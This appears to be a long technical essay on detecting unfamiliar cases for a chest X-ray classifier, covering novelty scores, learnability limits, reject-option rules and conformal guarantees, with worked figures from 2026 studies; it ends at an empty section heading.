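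These percentages leave out the questions that a model got right. The firm also publishes a combined score, which is in effect the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48. If it got x percent of the questions right and answered half of the rest wrongly, then x − 0.5(100 − x) = 48, so it got about 65 of every 100 questions right and about 17 wrong.

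| Model | Right answers | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | 17 |

Claude Opus 5.5 answered more questions correctly than either Gemini model but also gave several times as many wrong answers. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy, after Claude Fable 5.2. If Astra was right at least as often as Opus 5.5, it gave at most about 21 wrong answers per 100 questions, despite its rate of 59%.

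A low rate doesn't mean that a model answers many questions correctly, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in a very small model called MiniCPM5-1B. The test covers factual knowledge, and some of the facts a model gets wrong may have been in its training data. It measures what a model does when it lacks an answer, which matters for unseen cases, but not whether the model would detect an unfamiliar disease on an X-ray.

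### The claim that models only match patterns

Many people explain failures like these by saying that neural networks only match new inputs to patterns in their training data. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gives a well-known version of this argument in *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*. In the 1990s, he experimented with small neural networks and found that they coped with modest departures from their training examples but made systematic errors on inputs that differed more. Marcus attributes this to the way networks learn, which ties their behaviour to inputs similar to the examples, and argues that today's much larger networks have the same weakness.

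In this account, people also use abstract rules, which work even when a new case is very different from past examples. An English speaker can form the past tense of a newly invented verb by adding "-ed", even if it sounds like no other verb. Marcus also cites a crash involving an overturned double trailer. To avoid the trailer, a driver needs only the rule "don't run into big things". Phil Koopman, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, said of such crashes that a system trained without pictures of overturned trailers may not recognize one, whereas a person would see that something big was in the road.

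The X-ray experiments and OODBench fit this account, but the AI proofs of 2026 are hard to reconcile with its strongest form. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found it with the company's model, Claude. Nobody had solved the problem before, so the model could not have copied a solution from its training data. OpenAI's September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, also reports strong results on unfamiliar problems, with the model scoring 98% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles.

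In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but argues that the AI could not have found it alone. Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, guided the work for months. The work also relied on Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and on Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics written in Lean. Because Lean works by explicit logical rules, Marcus can fairly count the result as a success for combining neural networks with rule-based systems, as he has long recommended.

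Not all of the year's results depended on expert guidance. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a *Quanta Magazine* report that contrasts Alpöge's months of work with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. A model can therefore produce a new and correct argument with little human help.

These proofs do not show that a model will recognise a new disease. The Riemann hypothesis was a very familiar question with an unknown answer. Mathematicians had written about it for more than 160 years, and Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. The film in the opening example poses the opposite problem. Its correct label, "abnormal", is one of the two answers the model gives every day, but the image shows something the model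 has never seen. The proofs show that neural networks can do more than repeat answers from their training data. They are weaker evidence about how a network handles an unfamiliar input, and very little evidence about a small classifier trained on 20,000 X-rays.

### What a mechanical check adds

Mathematicians could accept the Riemann proof within a day because they did not have to trust the model. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard on the Xena blog, explains what checking a proof in Lean involves. People must establish that the formal statement means the same as the ordinary one, that the code compiles and proves that formal statement, and that the proof doesn't exploit a bug in Lean.

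*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that the 17-million-line proof met all four conditions. Experts had already vetted the statement, dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved the right theorem. Several proof checkers accepted the proof, including two that have themselves been proved unable to accept a false one. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check in which all 175,187 files compiled and a second, independently written checker found no errors.

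The first condition still depends on human judgement. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean that looks right but lets the numbers be zero. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, but it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Of the 290 OpenAI papers that came with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did. OpenAI later withdrew three of its papers, none of which had Lean code, over a sign error.

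A mechanical check also makes a model useful when most of its attempts fail. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in 1% of its attempts and makes 500 independent attempts. The probability that at least one is correct is:

1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99.3%

Lean can identify the correct attempt, so the user nearly always ends up with a valid proof. Without a check, a user who chose an attempt at random would be right 1% of the time. The hospital group has no such check. If it ran its model 500 times on the film with the unknown disease, the model would return "normal" each time, and the group could not detect the error from the answers.

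Marcus and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, disagree about the importance of the Riemann proof, but both think that how far the success will spread depends largely on how much of a task someone can test. Marcus expects little benefit in fields such as medicine, where formal checking is hard. Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), expects the methods to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", and he includes AI research itself in that category.

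A program can check parts of many official decisions. If a model refuses someone a housing benefit, a program can confirm that the model applied the income limit correctly to the figures on the form, but not that the figures are true or that the form captures an unusual household. Similarly, a program can check that a diagnostic report names the correct patient and doesn't contradict itself, but only a further scan, a laboratory test or the course of the illness can show whether the patient has the disease. That evidence may arrive weeks later, and a patient with a "normal" report may never have the further test.

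Lean applies the same rules to a new theorem as to an old one, so it is as reliable on a problem nobody has solved as on a textbook exercise. By contrast, somebody has to develop medical tests for each disease. When COVID-19 first appeared, hospitals had no laboratory test for it, so they could not have confirmed a model's diagnosis even if it had been right.

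## Flagging unseen cases as they arrive

A hospital can screen each film before accepting the model's answer, although it cannot check the diagnosis itself the way Lean checks a proof. A program computes a novelty score for the film, and the system sends the film to a human reviewer if the score is too high. Hodge and colleagues treat such a program as a run-time monitor, which engineers install alongside the model with a plan for responding to alerts.

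### From a film to a flag

To set up the monitor, the hospital group chooses a formula that gives each film a score. It applies the formula to 2,000 ordinary films not used in training and sets the threshold so that the 100 highest scores, or 5%, lie above it. When a new film arrives, the program scores it and sends it to a radiologist if the score exceeds the threshold.

The group needs no unseen films to do all this. It can control how many ordinary films it flags by mistake, but it can't tell how many unseen films will score below the threshold. To estimate that, it must score films of diseases that it withheld from training. Researchers usually set the threshold to accept 95% of ordinary cases, then report the pass rate, the share of OOD cases that are also accepted. They also report AUROC, which here measures how often an OOD case gets a higher novelty score than an ordinary one. A detector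 that assigned scores at random would have a pass rate of 95% and an AUROC of 0.5.

The 2,000 films should have the same mix as the films in daily use. Suppose the group takes them from its balanced dataset, and 9% of the abnormal films and 1% of the normal ones score above the threshold. The system would flag 5% of films in the balanced set but only 1.8% in daily use, where a tenth of films are abnormal. The group could have set a lower threshold and caught more unseen films with the effort it had planned.

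### Scores from the model's answers

The simplest novelty score uses the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability of the model's top answer:

novelty = 1 − max p(answer k)

The film with the unknown disease has a top probability of 98.2%, so its novelty score is 0.018. An ordinary film that the model labels "normal" with 90% confidence scores 0.1 and so looks more novel.

The energy score also uses the overall size of the raw scores, which softmax ignores:

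energy = −T × ln[exp(z_1/T) + exp(z_2/T) + … + exp(z_K/T)]

The constant T is often 1, and a higher energy indicates a more novel case. Raw scores of 3.1 and −0.9 give an energy of −3.12, while −6 and −10 give 5.98, although softmax gives both pairs a top probability of 98.2%. If ordinary films usually have energies near −3, the energy score flags the film with −6 and −10 but not the film with the unknown disease, whose raw scores are 3.1 and −0.9.

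### Scores from the model's features

Just before its last layer, a network reduces each film to a list of numbers called features. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a film's features lie from those of the training films, allowing for how much each feature normally varies:

distance to label c = (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

novelty = the smallest of these distances

Here f is the new film's list of features, μ_c is the average list for training films with label c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. Suppose there are only two features, which are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A film that differs from the average by 2 units has a distance of (2/2)² = 1 if the difference is in the first feature and (2/0.5)² = 16 if it is in the second.

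### What the scores measure

Li and colleagues argue that none of these scores measures the probability that a case came from outside the training distribution, which is what the user wants to know. Their work extends *Position: Supervised Classifiers Answer the Wrong Questions for OOD Detection* (2025), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML. A score based on the model's answers measures how hard it is to choose among the known labels, while a score based on features measures how unusual the network's internal representation is.

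In their example, a cat-and-dog model receives a picture of an airplane, and both scores can fail to flag it. The softmax score stays low if the model is confident, and the Mahalanobis distance stays low if the model's representation of the airplane resembles that of an ordinary cat.

Li and colleagues produced this failure with real images. They trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then gave it pictures of dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537 for detecting the dogs, barely better than guessing. A smaller network trained only on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

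The radiology model that mistook an apple for a breast prosthesis may have failed in a similar way. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* includes a heat map of the image areas that influenced the answer, and the apple stands out. The model had detected the unfamiliar object but labelled it with the closest term it had learnt.

Models can also be uncertain about ordinary cases. Many photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, show several objects that each deserve a label. Models are less certain about these photographs, even though they come from the same source as the training data. When Li and colleagues used uncertainty scores to distinguish them from true OOD images, the AUROC was only about 0.6. A hospital that uses such a score should expect many of the flagged cases to be ambiguous films of familiar diseases.

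Li and colleagues also tested 14 image models on three collections of OOD images: objects outside the 1,000 categories, textures, and plants and animals. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary images, maximum softmax probability let through 66.5% of the OOD images. The energy score and two similar measures also let through more than 60% on average.

In one test, a language model judged whether one sentence follows from another, and about 95% of sentence pairs from an unfamiliar source passed without being flagged. The model may still have judged many of them correctly, because they had the same possible answers as the training data.

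### The oracle test

Li and colleagues tested how much a better detection formula could help by training a linear classifier on the features of both ordinary and OOD images. They call it an oracle because a detector in real use has no labelled OOD cases to learn from. On the harder collections, even the oracle could not fully separate the two groups, and the researchers count its remaining error as irreducible. That may be slightly too strong, since a more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.

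Irrelevant features caused most of the remaining gap for the newer kind of network in the test. When the researchers used OOD images to select the most useful combinations of features, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the combinations that worked best for one collection of images made detection worse on the others. If the hospital group tuned its score on tuberculosis, the score might become worse at detecting some other unseen disease.

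An independent study, *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026), found a similar gap when it compared the two kinds of detector in 19 settings. Classifiers with access to OOD labels had AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector fitted only to ordinary data closed the gap. The gap varied widely. For office memos withheld from a document model, the Mahalanobis distance reached 0.937 and the classifier with labels 0.985. For one category of newsgroup posts, the detectors without labels scored between 0.51 and 0.60, and the classifier with labels scored 0.882.

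Balachandran also found that the memos counted as OOD in the original test were still among the training documents, an error that a hospital could easily repeat. A detector that measures how the network responds to small disturbances had an AUROC of 0.326, worse than guessing, because it correctly scored the memos as familiar. After Balachandran removed them and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.911. So when the hospital group withholds tuberculosis, it must remove those films from both the model's training data and the data that set the novelty score.

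### Training with examples of the unfamiliar

Engineers can also show the model some OOD cases during training. In outlier exposure, they add a second term to the quantity that training tries to reduce:

training loss = average error on ordinary films + α × average distance from an even split on outlier films

The constant α sets how much the outliers count. The hospital group's model has two answers, so an even split is 50% "normal" and 50% "abnormal". Before multiplication by α, an outlier that the model labels "normal" with 98.2% confidence adds a penalty of 2.02, compared with a minimum of 0.69 at an even split. Training therefore pushes the model towards uncertainty on films like the outliers.

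Li and colleagues tested this on a network that recognises ten kinds of object, using photographs of other things as the outliers. Detection improved for most collections of new classes, but not for handwritten digits, which look very different from photographs. The model's accuracy on the ten familiar objects fell by more than 10% when the pictures were blurred, noisy or otherwise changed, and it also fell on ordinary pictures. The hospital group might see a similar loss on films from a new scanner that the model could otherwise have read correctly.

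An added "anything else" label has a related weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network labeled bottles and cans "anything else", but often failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured how much of the benefit of fitting a detector on known OOD examples carries over to new ones. They fitted the detector to features from unchanged image models, then tested it either on fresh images from an OOD collection used in the fitting or on a collection that was not used. The table gives the AUROC of their widest linear detector as a percentage.

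| Ordinary images | Score with no OOD data | Fitted detector, familiar OOD collection | Fitted detector, new OOD collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 89.1 | 98.9 | 91.7 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 categories) | 80.8 | 94.5 | 74.7 |

On ImageNet, about three-quarters of the apparent gain disappeared on a new collection. On CIFAR-100, the fitted detector did worse than a score that used no OOD data. The detector had largely learnt to recognise particular collections. Choosing a single constant on a separate validation collection caused no such problem, so the hospital group could reasonably tune one number on tuberculosis films. It should be much more cautious about a detector with hundreds of adjustable weights, and should test either method on a disease not used in tuning.

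### Ensembles and density models

An ensemble consists of several networks that engineers train separately on the same task, for example from different random starting points. Their disagreement can serve as a novelty score:

total uncertainty = average uncertainty of the networks + disagreement between them

Suppose one network gives "normal" a 95% probability and another gives it 5%. Their average is 50%, the same as if both had given 50%, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit in both cases. Disagreement between the networks accounts for 0.71 bits of that in the first case and none in the second, where the film is probably just ambiguous.

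Li and colleagues object that disagreement shrinks as the networks train on more ordinary data, and that with unlimited data it would disappear even though unseen diseases would still exist. In their experiment, detection got worse as the training set grew, until it was about as poor as with a single model. But they varied only the network's last layer, so the result doesn't show how much a full ensemble would help a group with 20,000 films.

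A density model estimates p(x), the probability density of each possible input under the ordinary data, and flags inputs with a low value. But rare inputs can still belong to the ordinary data. Li and colleagues imagine ordinary data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so a model of breeds would give every dog a much higher novelty score than any cat.

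A perfect density model of ordinary cases can be worse at detecting OOD cases than a badly wrong one. Suppose ordinary cases follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD cases follow one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. The correct density model flags values far from 0 in either direction, including very low values that almost never come from the OOD source, and its AUROC is 0.86. A wrong model centred far to the left would flag only high values and reach 0.92.

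Real density models sometimes fail much more severely. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) lists earlier results in which small photographs of objects are the ordinary data and pictures of house numbers are OOD. The likelihood from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, had an AUROC of 0.091. This means that in about nine out of ten pairs of one object photograph and one house number, the model scored the house number as more ordinary.

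In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Zhang and Wischik argue that the principled choice is instead the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable an input is under the OOD source with how probable it is under the ordinary one. This is much closer to what the user wants to know, but it requires some description of the OOD source, which nobody has for an unknown disease. A poor substitute for that description can give poor results. One likelihood-ratio method in Barkley and colleagues' list had an AUROC of 0.064 on the same house numbers.

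### Whether larger models solve the problem

Models that learn from more varied data develop more features, so they are more likely to have one that reveals an unfamiliar case. Li and colleagues found that detection improved slowly with scale. Even with the largest of 12 models, the oracle's error on the hardest collection was above 5%, and the best usable score did worse than the oracle.

Results from 2026 are more encouraging. Barkley and colleagues took features from DINOv3, an image model trained on unlabelled pictures, and applied the Mahalanobis distance without class labels or further training. On two difficult image collections, the average AUROC was 0.707 for the small version, 0.797 for the medium and 0.887 for the large. A more elaborate detector had almost the same score on the large version, so the choice of formula may matter less as models improve. AUROC also rose with model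 size in the Qwen3 language models, from 0.856 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.903 at 4 billion, on a test with unfamiliar user requests. The more elaborate detector took about 5 milliseconds per request and could run before the model began to write its answer.

Current detectors still fail on difficult images. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) searched ImageNet's own test photographs for pictures that belong to none of its 1,000 categories. They found 655, including a photo of a fish called a Denison barb that ImageNet labels as an electric ray. They then tested eight image classifiers with 21 novelty scores. The lowest pass rate was 64.4%, from a DINOv3 model with about 7 billion parameters.

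The pass rate depends heavily on the test collection. EVA02-L, the most accurate classifier in the study, had a pass rate of 65.0% on the new collection, but 16.9% on an older one called NINCO and 1.2% on photographs of plants. On the objects outside ImageNet's categories that Li and colleagues used, it was 18.8%. That figure is probably too low, because EVA02-L had also trained on the larger database from which those objects came. The new collection is unusually hard by design, since people had already mistaken every picture in it for something familiar. An unseen disease that resembles pneumonia may be more like those pictures than like the photographs of plants.

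Rozumnyi and colleagues got better results from models that match pictures to words. They had a language model list about 20 close relatives of each ImageNet category, around 19,600 names in all, and flagged pictures that matched these names better than the real categories. The pass rate of the best model fell to 51.3%, and adding general dictionary words brought it to 51.2%. When the researchers supplied the correct names of the unfamiliar objects, it fell to 6.0%, so the model's features could separate most of the pictures once it had the right names. The hospital group could try this with goitre and other known diseases missing from its training data, but a list written in 2018 could not have included COVID-19.

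Models trained on general photographs may also do worse on specialised images. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces a dataset of 3.1 million images, tested detectors based on CLIP, a widely used model that matches pictures to words. These detectors generally did worse than specialised ones, and the researchers conclude that such models cannot be a universal solution. X-rays are specialised too, so results on photographs may not carry over to the hospital group's images.

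Choosing the most accurate classifier does not guarantee good detection either. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of the same network that differed only in their training. Their results contradict the common assumption that higher accuracy on ordinary images brings better OOD detection. Li and colleagues compared 54 models of many designs and found that accuracy and detection usually improved together until accuracy reached about 75%. Above that, detection varied much more, depending partly on the data used in the models' earlier training.

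### What the learnability theorems rule out

Better models and more data might eventually close these gaps, but theory sets some limits. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, consider an algorithm that learns only from ordinary cases. Later cases come from a mixture of the ordinary source and an unknown OOD source:

D = (1 − π) × D_in + π × D_out

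The fraction π of OOD cases is also unknown. Detection is learnable for a given set of mixtures if a single algorithm's error approaches the lowest possible value on every mixture in the set as the training set grows.

Fang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do this for every possible mixture. The main obstacle is overlap, where the same film could come from either source. The best decision then depends on how often the OOD source produces such films, and ordinary films contain no information about that. An early tumour that leaves a film looking normal creates this problem.

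Fang and colleagues showed that even when OOD cases don't overlap with ordinary ones, a common type of network can learn to detect them only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital X-rays technically meet this condition, because each pixel has a limited number of values, but there are so many possible images that the theorem gives no reason to expect that a training set of 20,000 is enough. Detection is more promising for OOD images that differ clearly from ordinary ones in both content and style. The researchers conclude that we shouldn't expect one detector to work everywhere.

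In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) examined which further assumptions would make detection possible and whether one could predict how many training examples an algorithm would need.

| Assumption about ordinary and OOD cases | Is detection learnable? |
|---|---|
| They do not overlap | Not always, even with unlimited data |
| A gap of known minimum size separates them | Yes, and the number of examples is known in advance if the ordinary cases lie within a region of limited size |
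| They do not overlap, and the probability density of one group changes smoothly | Yes, with the same condition for knowing the number in advance |
| They do not overlap, and the ordinary cases fill a region without dents or holes | Not always, if each case has two or more measurements |
| As in the row above, and the ordinary cases also have a probability density | Yes, but the number of examples cannot always be known in advance |

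The easiest case to picture has a gap, where every OOD film differs from every ordinary film by more than some distance τ. A new film within τ of any training film must be ordinary, so the program can accept it and flag everything else. It never accepts an OOD film, and it flags fewer ordinary films as the training set grows.

To use this guarantee, the hospital group would need a measure of distance in which the gap exists, and would need to know τ for diseases nobody has seen. In Li and colleagues' experiment with cats and dogs, the features left no such gap. Garov and Chaudhuri think detectors may still work reasonably well in practice, because real data and benchmarks are less difficult than the worst cases in the theorems. That is plausible for many familiar kinds of change, but the group has no way to confirm that it will be true of the next new disease.

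### What 5,021 flags would contain

The hospital group expects about 60 of its 100,000 films a year to be unseen cases, an estimate based on the conditions that appear only once in its training data. Suppose its detector wrongly flags 5% of ordinary films and misses 60% of unseen ones, which is slightly better than the average for maximum softmax probability in Li and colleagues' benchmark.

- Ordinary films flagged: 5% of 99,940 = 4,997
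- Unseen films flagged: 40% of 60 = 24
- All films flagged: 4,997 + 24 = 5,021
- Films that pass: 100,000 − 5,021 = 94,979, of which 36 are unseen

Only one flagged film in 209 is unseen. A random selection of 5,021 films would contain about three unseen ones, so the detector does eight times better than chance, but it still misses 36 unseen films, more than half of the total. Some of those 36 may do no harm, because the model may correctly label them "abnormal". Some of the 4,997 ordinary films it flags are also worth a radiologist's time, because they are ambiguous and the model is more likely to be wrong about them.

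The number of flags is almost useless for judging how good the detector is. The table applies pass rates from the image tests to the group's 60 films, again with 5% of ordinary films flagged.

| Pass rate | Where it comes from | Unseen films caught | Unseen films that pass | All films flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | Plants, in Rozumnyi and colleagues | 59 | 1 | 5,056 |
| 16.9% | NINCO, in Rozumnyi and colleagues | 50 | 10 | 5,047 |
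| 51.2% | Best result on Fi-ImageNet-1k | 29 | 31 | 5,026 |
| 66.5% | Average for softmax in Li and colleagues | 20 | 40 | 5,017 |

These rates come from photographs, so they show a range of possibilities and do not predict how a detector would perform on X-rays. The radiologists would see roughly 5,000 flagged films in every row, so they could not tell from their workload whether the system was missing one unseen film a year or 40.

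A lower threshold would catch more unseen films, but the number of flags rises quickly. Suppose the novelty scores of ordinary and unseen films follow bell curves of equal width. A detector that catches 40% of unseen films while flagging 5% of ordinary ones then has an AUROC of about 0.84. Even so, the group would have to flag about 46,000 films a year to catch 54 of the 60 unseen films. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed film does and how many films the radiologists can read.

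All these figures depend on the scanners staying the same. If the group buys a scanner that takes a fifth of its films and produces images unusual enough to exceed the threshold, the system could flag almost 20,000 extra films that the model might read correctly. Li and colleagues advise designers to decide first whether to detect such a change or have the model cope with it. The group could have radiologists check a few hundred films from the new scanner and, if the model reads them correctly, add them to the ordinary films used to set the score and the threshold.

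## Setting the rule for when the model decides alone

After the detector has flagged 5,021 films, the hospital group has 94,979 left, 36 of them unseen. The model saves no work if radiologists read them all, but if it decides them all, it will decide some on which it is barely better than a guess. The usual way to choose for each film is to compare the expected cost of an error with the cost of a review.

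### Chow's rule

Suppose a review costs 2 units, an error costs 100, and the radiologist is always right. If the model has a probability p of being wrong about a film, letting it decide costs 100p on average, and sending the film to the radiologist costs 2. The model should decide alone when:

p × 100 < 2, which means p < 2%

Researchers call this Chow's rule, after Chi-Keung Chow, who published the standard form in 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee et al., 2021) states it for any number of possible answers. The model decides alone when its top probability is above 1 − c, where c is the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. Here c is 0.02, so the top probability must be above 0.98. If c were above 0.5, a model with two possible answers would never send a case for review, because the more likely answer always has a probability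 of at least 0.5.

The two kinds of error may carry different penalties. If the penalty is 100 units for a missed disease and 20 for a false alarm, the model can issue "normal" when the probability of disease is below 2%, and "abnormal" when the probability of a healthy chest is below 10%.

The rule needs probabilities that are correct for the films in daily use, so the group first has to correct for its balanced dataset. Suppose the group skips this correction and assigns a loss of 100 to every error. The model would then report "abnormal" without review on films it scored at 98%, although about 15% of films with that score are normal in daily use. It would also send radiologists many films that it scored as 2% to 15% likely to be abnormal, when the true probability is below 2%.

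Even with the correction, the rule fails on the film with the unknown disease. The model gives "normal" a probability of 99.8%, so the expected loss from deciding appears to be only 0.2 units, and the film goes out without review. Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that deep networks often estimate such probabilities badly. Because Chow's rule depends only on which side of the threshold a case falls, they train classifiers to predict the side directly. This avoids one source of error, but the classifiers still learn from the same films, which include no examples of the unknown disease.

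### Selective risk and automated share

The selective risk is the average cost of the model's errors on the films it decides alone:

selective risk = total cost of errors on films the model decides / number of films it decides

If the model decides 80,000 of the 100,000 films and gets 400 wrong, its automated share is 80%, its error rate is 0.5%, and its selective risk is 0.5 units per film.

Some hospitals will not want to measure the harm of a missed diagnosis and the value of a radiologist's time in the same units. They can instead set a maximum selective risk and automate as much as possible within it, or set a minimum automated share and minimize the risk. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that both approaches lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, with only the threshold set differently. Under each rule, the model decides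 the cases whose expected loss is below the threshold.

A limit on the average error rate can let the model decide films that a limit on each film's chance of error would exclude. Suppose the model has a 0.5% chance of error on each of 80,000 films and a 3% chance on each of another 10,000. If it decides all 90,000, it makes about 700 errors, or 0.8%, which meets a target of 1%. Chow's rule would send the 10,000 to a radiologist, because the average loss per film is 3 units if the model decides and 2 if a radiologist reviews it.

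*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) gives an example of how the automated share falls as the threshold rises. A program assigned 10,000 hospital admissions to 12 care pathways, and Doku measured its accuracy on the admissions it would have decided alone.

| Confidence threshold | Automated share | Accuracy on those admissions | Approximate number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 34.8% | 6,500 |
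| 0.2 | 84% | 38.7% | 5,100 |
| 0.4 | 23% | 64.3% | 820 |
| 0.6 | 8% | 86.4% | 110 |
| 0.8 | 3% | 93.0% | 20 |
| 0.95 | 0.9% | 98.6% | 1 |

This program was wrong about most admissions, so a good X-ray model would need to send a much smaller share of its cases to human review to reach the same accuracy. The last row covers only about 90 admissions, so one more error would have changed its accuracy noticeably.

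The trade-off between deciding more cases and making fewer errors depends on how well the confidence scores rank the cases. If a model is right on 94% of films and its scores rank every correct answer above every wrong one, it can decide 94% of films without an error. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) studied the gap between this ideal and what real models achieve, and found that calibration alone cannot fix errors in the ranking. Calibration adjusts the scores so that, for example, answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. The usual calibration methods leave most of the order unchanged, so a wrong answer that ranked above a right one usually still does.

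### When a stricter threshold makes things worse

People tend to assume that raising the threshold makes the remaining decisions more accurate. Doku's theorem gives the exact condition for this. Take a low threshold and a higher one, and let w be the share of cases above the low threshold that are also above the high one:

accuracy above the low threshold = w × accuracy above the high threshold + (1 − w) × accuracy between the two

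Raising the threshold sends the cases between the old and new thresholds to human review. The model's accuracy on the cases it still decides alone rises if it was less accurate on the removed cases than on the remaining ones, and falls if it was more accurate. Suppose the model is right on 97% of 10,000 films with confidence between 90% and 95%, and on 94% of 10,000 films with confidence above 95%. Raising the threshold from 90% to 95% lowers its accuracy from 95.5% to 94%. Doku calls the band between these thresholds an inversion zone. A new disease could create one if the model confidently calls it "normal".

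Doku acknowledges that the algebra is simple, and the more useful part of the work is about when inversions occur. Doku distinguishes uncertainty due to missing data, such as a rare diagnosis with few examples, from uncertainty due to a change in circumstances. In one test, a program predicted how viewers would rate films and used the number of past ratings as its measure of confidence. For viewers with no rating history, its typical error fell steadily from 1.057 to 1.012 rating points as it dropped the least certain quarter of its predictions. Doku also trained the program on early ratings and tested it on later ones, by which time tastes had changed in a way that the number of old ratings didn't reflect. The error then fell from 1.027 to 1.021 after the program dropped the first 10% of its predictions, but rose to 1.035 at 25%.

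Disagreement among five separately trained models worked much better on the later ratings, with the error falling from 1.024 to 1.001. A classifier trained to predict which cases would have large errors did not transfer well. Its AUROC dropped from 0.71 on the training ratings to 0.62 on later ones. The differences in rating error are small, and film ratings are very different from X-rays, but a hospital can easily run the same check. It can sort recent X-rays with known diagnoses into bands by the model's confidence and look for inversions, where the model is more accurate in one band than in the bands above it. The check can't reveal an inversion caused by a disease that has not yet appeared.

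### What conformal prediction and risk control guarantee

A hospital that wants more than a good result on past films can use conformal prediction, which provides a guarantee for any model, however poor, by returning a set of answers instead of one. The group takes 2,000 films with known diagnoses that it didn't use in training, and scores each by 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and notes the 1,901st. For a new film, it keeps every answer that would score no higher than this score.

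If the new film comes from the same source as the 2,000, its score is equally likely to take any of the 2,001 places in the combined order. The set therefore contains the right answer with a probability of at least 1,901/2,001, or 95%. The group could let the model decide when the set contains one answer and ask a radiologist when it contains both.

The 95% is an average over all films, and the model may do worse on the films it decides alone. Suppose 80,000 films get a single answer and 20,000 get both. Sets with both answers are never wrong, so all 5,000 permitted errors could fall among the 80,000, an error rate of 6.25%. *Conformal risk control* extends the method from wrong sets to other measures of loss, but Yu and Liu (2026) explain in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* that the standard version also bounds the average over all cases.

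Risk-controlled selection limits the error rate on the cases the model decides. In its simplest form, the group fixes a threshold and checks the calibration films above it. If the true error rate were 2%, the probability of seeing no errors in 149 films would be 0.98^149, or just under 5%. So 149 films without an error are enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 2%. For a rate below 0.1%, the group would need about 3,000 films without an error. Trying ten thresholds and keeping the best makes a lucky result more likely, and the simplest correction for this raises the number of films needed for the 2% limit from 149 to 263. Yu and Liu's method also guarantees that the model decides a minimum share of cases and puts a lower limit on the overall benefit. If the data are insufficient, it reports that no threshold qualifies.

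All these guarantees require new films to come from the same source as the calibration films. Suppose the group has shown that the error rate is below 2%, and the true rate is 1%. It then buys a scanner that produces a fifth of the films the model decides, and the model gets 10% of those wrong. The overall error rate becomes 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%, but the certified limit is still 2%. Yu and Liu say they do not claim that their guarantee holds after such a shift.

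A model can miss every case of an unseen disease and still meet the guarantee, even when the mix of films hasn't changed since calibration. If 60 in 100,000 films show the disease, a calibration set of 2,000 would contain about one. Missing all 60 would raise the model's error rate over the year by only 0.06 percentage points, which could easily fit within a 2% limit.

### A guarantee for arbitrary new cases

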